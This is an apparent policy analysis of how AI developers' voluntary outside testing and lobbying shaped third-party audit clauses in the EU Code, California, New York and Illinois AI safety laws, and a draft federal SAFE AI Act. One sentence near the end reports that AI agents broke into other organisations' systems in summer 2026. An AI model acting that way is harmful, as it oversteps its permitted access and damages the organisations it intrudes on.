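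Suppose a draft law requires 40 days of outside testing. Larkfield, the hypothetical developer, already gives testers 20 days, asks legislators to require only 20, and succeeds. Its tests may have convinced them that 20 days was enough. But they might also have changed the number because:

- Larkfield's lobbyists met them more often than anyone else did;
- its engineers explained why the extra 20 days would add little, which they could have done without ever hiring a tester;
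- its investors had threatened to pay for campaigns against them at the next election.

If a trade group with no experience of outside testing also asked for 20 days, the change might have happened without Larkfield's tests. The tests probably mattered if legislators cited the results when they changed the number.

The table shows how the clauses changed.

| Text | Date | What companies would have to do |
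|---|---|---|
| EU Code, first draft | November 2024 | Ensure independent expert testing before release |
| EU Code, final | July 2025 | Use outside evaluators for each systemic risk, with two exceptions |
| California SB 1047 | Vetoed in 2024 | Submit to third-party audits |
| SB 53, with committee amendments | July 2025 | Publish details of testers' access; have yearly audits from 2030 |
| SB 53, final | September 2025 | Summarise the extent of outsiders' involvement |
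| New York RAISE Act, as introduced | March 2025 | Have yearly audits as soon as the law took effect |
| RAISE Act, as passed | June 2025 | Keep records that would let third parties repeat its tests |
| RAISE Act, final | March 2026 | Summarise the extent of outsiders' involvement |
| Illinois SB 315, first amendment | May 2026 | Have yearly audits from 2027; summarise outsiders' involvement |
| SB 315, final | July 2026 | Have yearly audits from 2028; summarise outsiders' involvement |

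### The European Code

Under the first draft of the Code, signatories would "ensure sufficient independent expert testing before deployment", according to The Decoder's *EU AI office proposes external testing for large-scale models*. The draft gave the AI Office and "appropriate third-party evaluators" as examples of possible testers. The Decoder noted that this went further than the Act, and that the Commission could give the Code general validity across the EU. Even companies that did not plan to sign therefore had a reason to care about the wording.

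The drafters published a third version of the Code in March 2025. The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025) describes it as more streamlined, with commitments refined in response to feedback. About 1,000 stakeholders were taking part by then, and the Commission offered model providers their own workshops. Technology's Legal Edge (2025), a blog by the law firm DLA Piper, mentions discussions about removing the requirement for external evaluation. The final Code kept the requirement for most circumstances.

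The final clause was in some ways easier on companies than the first draft. It no longer gave the AI Office as an example of a tester, and it contained the exceptions for similarly safe models and for companies that searched for evaluators without success.

Early testing probably did not earn companies these concessions. The workshops were for model providers in general, so a company could put its case to the drafters without a record of outside testing. On the length of tests, the Code also went against the interests of companies with existing arrangements. Anthropic's outside testers had about a week with Claude Sonnet 4 in May 2025, but the Code published that July gave 20 business days as its example, so the drafters did not just copy existing practice.

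Existing practice may instead have helped the drafters keep the requirement, because it is harder to argue that outside testing is unworkable when several leading companies already allow it. If so, early testing did influence the Code, but in favour of a stricter rule than some participants wanted.

### California

SB 1047 would have required developers to assess risks and put safeguards in place before releasing a model, subject to third-party auditing. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) reports that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, objecting that it was not "informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities". He then convened the expert group whose report led the committee to add yearly audits to SB 53 in July 2025.

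The July version of SB 53 would also have required a company to publish how much time and access outside testers had before release, whether they were independent, and what limits it had placed on their work or on what they could tell the public. If Larkfield had given a group two days with a model and forbidden it to publish, Larkfield would have had to disclose that. Under the final law, it can simply say that one outside group took part.

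The two best-known early testers did not ask for this change. Anthropic wanted companies to disclose more detail about their tests, but the final law required less than the July version. When Anthropic endorsed the bill that September, it also said it would have preferred federal rules to a patchwork of state ones.

OpenAI made the most direct attempt to turn early compliance into a legal advantage. In 2025 it asked California to accept compliance with European or federal arrangements in place of the state's own requirements. OpenAI would have benefited immediately, because it had signed the EU Code and already had a testing agreement with the federal government. California granted very little of the request. Under the state's law, developers can follow a federal rule instead of the state's only when reporting serious incidents, and following the EU Code does not count toward compliance.

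The critics of SB 53 got more of what they wanted than Anthropic and OpenAI did. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, opposed the bill, and the California Chamber of Commerce and several technology associations opposed it unless it was amended. Legislators made the law less demanding by removing the audits and most of the detail about testers, though these groups' lobbying may not have been the reason. The changes did not bring the bill closer to what Anthropic and OpenAI had publicly requested.

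### New York

Assemblymember Alex Bores introduced the RAISE Act in March 2025. The New York State Assembly's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) would have required a large developer to "annually retain a third party to perform an independent audit" of its compliance. The auditor would have reported any violations it found, and the state's Attorney General could have requested the full report.

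Eight trade groups and think tanks attacked this clause in a joint letter, which the R Street Institute published as *Coalition Urges New York Lawmakers to Avoid Heavy-Handed AI Mandates*. They argued that audits would be hardest on new developers with few resources. This argument was weak because the bill covered only companies that had spent more than $100 million on computing to train frontier models. The groups also objected to fines based on a company's spending on computing. CCIA, a trade association that signed the letter, appears to date it to 12 May (CCIA, 2025).

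Legislators amended the bill on 16 May and again on 9 June, according to the legislation tracker Plural Policy. The version that both houses passed in June, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), contains no audit clause. It also replaced the fines based on computing costs with fixed limits. A company that had spent $1 billion on computing could have faced a fine of $50 million for a first violation under the March text, but no more than $10 million under the June text. The final law reduced the maximum for a first violation to $1 million.

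The audit requirement had been removed from the bill by June 2025, but several later accounts misdate the removal. Two law firm articles, Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) and DWT's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), describe the requirement as part of the law that Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025. The bill texts show that the signed law did not include it. The amendment that the New York State Senate later adopted repealed the law "as proposed in legislative bills numbers S. 6953-B and A. 6453-B", and S. 6953-B is the June text without an audit. MultiState's *New York Governor Must Decide Fate of AI Safety Bill* (2025) reported the removal that June and noted that developers were concerned about the cost and effectiveness of audits.

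The date matters because the industry's pressure on New York changed over time. In the spring, trade groups wrote letters. After the bill passed, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark said that some of its main definitions were too broad or unclear and that it could endanger smaller companies, according to Transformer's *Tech's scared of the RAISE Act*. In the autumn, trade groups urged Hochul to reject the bill (Bloomberg Government's *Tech Groups Ramp Up Lobbying With NY Gov. Hochul on AI Measure* (2025)). Meta and Alphabet, Google's parent company, focused their lobbying spending on bills like this one, according to Bloomberg Government's *Big Tech Spends Big on NY AI Regulation Lobbying* (2025).

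Leading the Future, a fund that spends on elections, made Bores its first named target, according to the Tech Oversight Project (2025), which campaigns for stricter regulation of technology companies. The fund's backers included the investor Marc Andreessen and, in a personal capacity, Greg Brockman of OpenAI. The fund launched after legislators had removed the audit, but this political threat could have affected the negotiations over the final law.

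Hochul reportedly threatened to veto the bill or replace all of it with California's law. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) describes the compromise, which used much of California's text but kept some of Bores's provisions. The compromise removed a ban on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk and stopped covering smaller models trained to imitate frontier models. Tech:NYC (2025), a local industry group, welcomed the closer match with California's law.

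Anthropic got new definitions after complaining about the old ones. But groups that did not build frontier models had also opposed New York's bill, and the governor had her own reason to want the same rules as California. The case is good evidence that the industry influenced the law, but little evidence that early testing helped.

### Illinois

A year later, the Illinois General Assembly's first *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), filed on 11 May, repeated New York's abandoned audit clause almost word for word. The clause became law after legislators changed it. The Senate passed the bill 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0.

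OpenAI and Anthropic testified in favour. *Bill Regulating Powerful AI Models Advances* (Schweikert, 2026) reported that opponents of the audit included TechNet, which represents technology executives, and the American Innovators Network, a coalition of startups and small AI companies. TechNet complained that auditors would have to make subjective judgements without national standards. The network's director said that audits would be expensive for startups and would break the pattern of three states following the same framework.

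A second *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026) followed eight days after the first. Some of its changes made the audit easier for companies:

- the duty would start in 2028 instead of 2027;
- the auditor would report whether the company had "substantially complied" and describe material deviations, instead of every violation it identified;
- the company could restrict how the auditor handled its documents, and redact the report before state officials saw it.

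The amendment also made the audit more rigorous by adding the rules on auditors' competence and independence.

Schweikert writes that legislators drew on recommendations and requests from Anthropic, the state's emergency management agency, Senate Republicans, and Secure AI, a nonprofit that wants stronger regulation, when they made the amendments. Schweikert does not say who asked for which change. The rules on competence were probably a response to the Senate's Republican leader, who had complained that nothing in the bill would stop his next-door neighbour from being an auditor. The rules on confidentiality seem more likely to have come from a developer.

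If the protections for sensitive documents came from Anthropic, they are the best evidence that early compliance led to influence over the rules. METR had already carried out its embedded assessment at Anthropic, so the company would have known from experience what an outsider needs to see and which documents are too sensitive to leave the building. But any company with valuable secrets might have asked for the same protection. Legislators also had a simpler reason to listen to Anthropic. A large developer's support made it harder for opponents to call the bill unworkable.

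In Illinois, OpenAI had earlier supported a different bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026). That bill would have protected a developer from liability for disasters it had not caused intentionally or recklessly, provided it published certain safety documents. A developer could also have met this condition by agreeing to follow EU safety requirements or by making a suitable agreement with a federal agency. OpenAI had asked California for a similar arrangement. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, later said that the company's blanket support for the bill was an oversight and that it had never supported the liability shield, according to WIRED's *Illinois Lawmakers Just Passed America’s Strongest AI Safety Bill*.

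SB 315 contains a much narrower version of this idea. The bill's first amendment would have let companies follow a federal rule instead of the state one only for incident reporting. In the final text, the Illinois General Assembly extended this to the whole Act, but only for federal rules that include equally strict audits. This moved the law slightly toward what OpenAI had wanted, but OpenAI's voluntary testing agreement with the federal government would not qualify, and neither would its signature on the EU Code.

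### Early testers and companies that refused

If complying early gave companies influence over the rules, those that did so should have got more of what they wanted than those that refused. Meta is the obvious comparison because it did not sign the EU Code. In June 2025, Transformer relayed a report that lobbyists for Meta, Google and Microsoft were pushing Congress to stop states from regulating AI.

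Meta does not seem to have lost any influence over state laws by refusing to sign the Code. New York's final law imposes the same duties on Meta as on Anthropic, because both are large developers. Google makes the comparison harder to interpret because it signed the Code and let outsiders test its models while its parent company spent heavily on lobbying in New York.

Anthropic was allowing outside tests both when New York dropped the audit clause in 2025 and when Illinois kept it in 2026, so its testing can't by itself explain why the two states reached different results. But its public position had changed, as it criticized New York's bill and later supported the one in Illinois. This suggests a company's support for a bill may matter more to legislators than its record of testing.

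This comparison has limits. Clark's published criticisms were about definitions, not audits, and came after New York had dropped the clause. Illinois legislators also had another year of evidence about what AI could do, including Anthropic's announcement of Mythos. They might have kept the audit even if Anthropic had opposed it.

### Evaluators inside companies

A more recent case suggests that early compliance can lead legislators to ask for more. In September 2026 the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI promised outside evaluators access similar to that of employees. By early December, three members of Congress were sponsoring a discussion draft, the SAFE AI Act, that would put government evaluators inside AI companies. A federal draft from June had relied on licensed private organisations for audits.

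The draft SAFE AI Act goes well beyond what the companies offered. Anthropic chooses its own evaluators and can end their access, whereas the draft's evaluators would be permanent and work for the government. The companies' promises may have inspired the draft, but it is not modelled on their own arrangements.

When companies adopt a practice voluntarily, they can weaken the objections to requiring it, which can lead legislators to demand more. Before September, a company could have argued that letting outsiders work in its offices would put its secrets at risk, but that argument is less convincing from a company that has already invited some in. A promise can also become the basis for a law. When New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act, Bores said that developers had promised to keep people safe and that the bill "simply ensures that they keep their promises", quoted in MLex's *New York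 lawmakers announce passage of frontier AI safety bill* (2025).

But the draft may have had little to do with the companies' promises. AI agents had broken into other organisations' systems that summer, which gave Congress a strong reason to want inspectors on site. Legislators could also have borrowed the idea from bank supervision, as Dario Amodei had. The other two major bills rely on independent verification organisations instead. A version of the SAFE AI Act written before September would help settle the matter, because if it already included government evaluators, the chief executives' promises can't have been the reason.

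### Capture or useful experience

Some critics see these histories as regulatory capture, in which an industry gains enough influence over its rules that they serve the industry instead of the public. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) says that New York "quietly stripped" the audit clause after negotiations that the industry heavily influenced. The report wrongly says that New York had first passed the clause, but the trade groups' letter supports its broader point about industry influence.

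Jonathan Iwry, a fellow at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton Accountable AI Lab, told Schweikert that the Illinois bill was a positive step, but that its modest standards could "get locked in as the long-term norm". A company might support a weak audit requirement now because it expects legislators to lose interest once they have passed a bill.

Daniel Didech, the bill's sponsor in the Illinois House, replied that legislators had looked into whether anyone could carry out the audits, and had found that both small specialist firms and large accounting firms could. That made them "comfortable keeping it in the bill", according to Capitol News Illinois' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*. Less than a year earlier, the California committee had wanted audits to wait until 2030. Companies that hire evaluators early can make a strict rule easier to pass if they help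 the auditing industry grow.

Newsom's veto of SB 1047 and the Carnegie Endowment's defence of SB 53 both rest on the idea that rules should follow evidence. But companies' experience with external testing is better evidence for some parts of a rule than for others. A company that has worked with outsiders can show legislators how to protect its secrets while an auditor does a proper job. Its past practice is a poor guide to how long a test should take, because the company may have chosen a week to suit its release schedule. Legislators who want to learn from early testing could ask the testers as well as the companies what went wrong and what there was no time to test.

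The critics' strongest case concerns a part of the state laws that has little to do with outside testing. All three states let a company write the safety framework it must follow, so the company can reduce its own obligations by wording the framework more vaguely, without having to persuade a legislator. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights points out that some existing frameworks are already too vague for an auditor to check meaningfully.

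Early practice probably influenced this part of the law. California's legislature cited companies' existing frameworks when it passed SB 53. Without them, legislators might have had to write detailed standards themselves or ask an agency to do so. But SB 1047 had also relied on developer-written safety protocols, and it added audits and a ban on releasing models that pose unreasonable risks. Existing frameworks may therefore explain why the laws rely on companies' own protocols, but not why California and New York ended up without the stricter duties.

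### Which model fits best

Denicolò's model, in which companies that can comply cheaply push for a tougher rule for everyone, fits Illinois better than it fits the other states. Two companies that already worked with outsiders supported mandatory audits, while much of the rest of the industry opposed them. NetChoice, CCIA and the Chamber of Progress campaigned against the bill, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights.

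The model fits even this case imperfectly. In the model, the early complier gains because the rule raises its rivals' costs. But the startups that objected most visibly are mostly too small for the Illinois law to cover, and the audit would probably cost a company like Google or Meta little relative to its revenue. OpenAI gave a different reason for its support, saying it wanted consistent state laws that could serve as a national standard. Both companies supported audits of their compliance, which is different from asking for compulsory tests of their models.

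The California and New York laws look more like the outcome Lutz and colleagues predict, in which early action by a leading firm leads to a weaker minimum standard. But in their model, the regulator asks for less because the leader has already committed to a certain level of quality. Legislators in both states weakened bills that trade groups had attacked, and there is no sign that they did so because Anthropic or OpenAI had settled on a particular way of testing.

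The models in which voluntary action prevents a law fit the evidence worst. Companies made voluntary promises about outside testing in 2023 and 2024, yet three states still passed laws. The leading developers also went ahead with testing while the rules were undecided, although some gave their testers only a week. Kotowski and colleagues' model suggests that a large firm might hold back in that situation. Heyes predicts that early volunteers will do less once a law applies, but this cannot yet be checked in Illinois, where the first audits are more than a year away.
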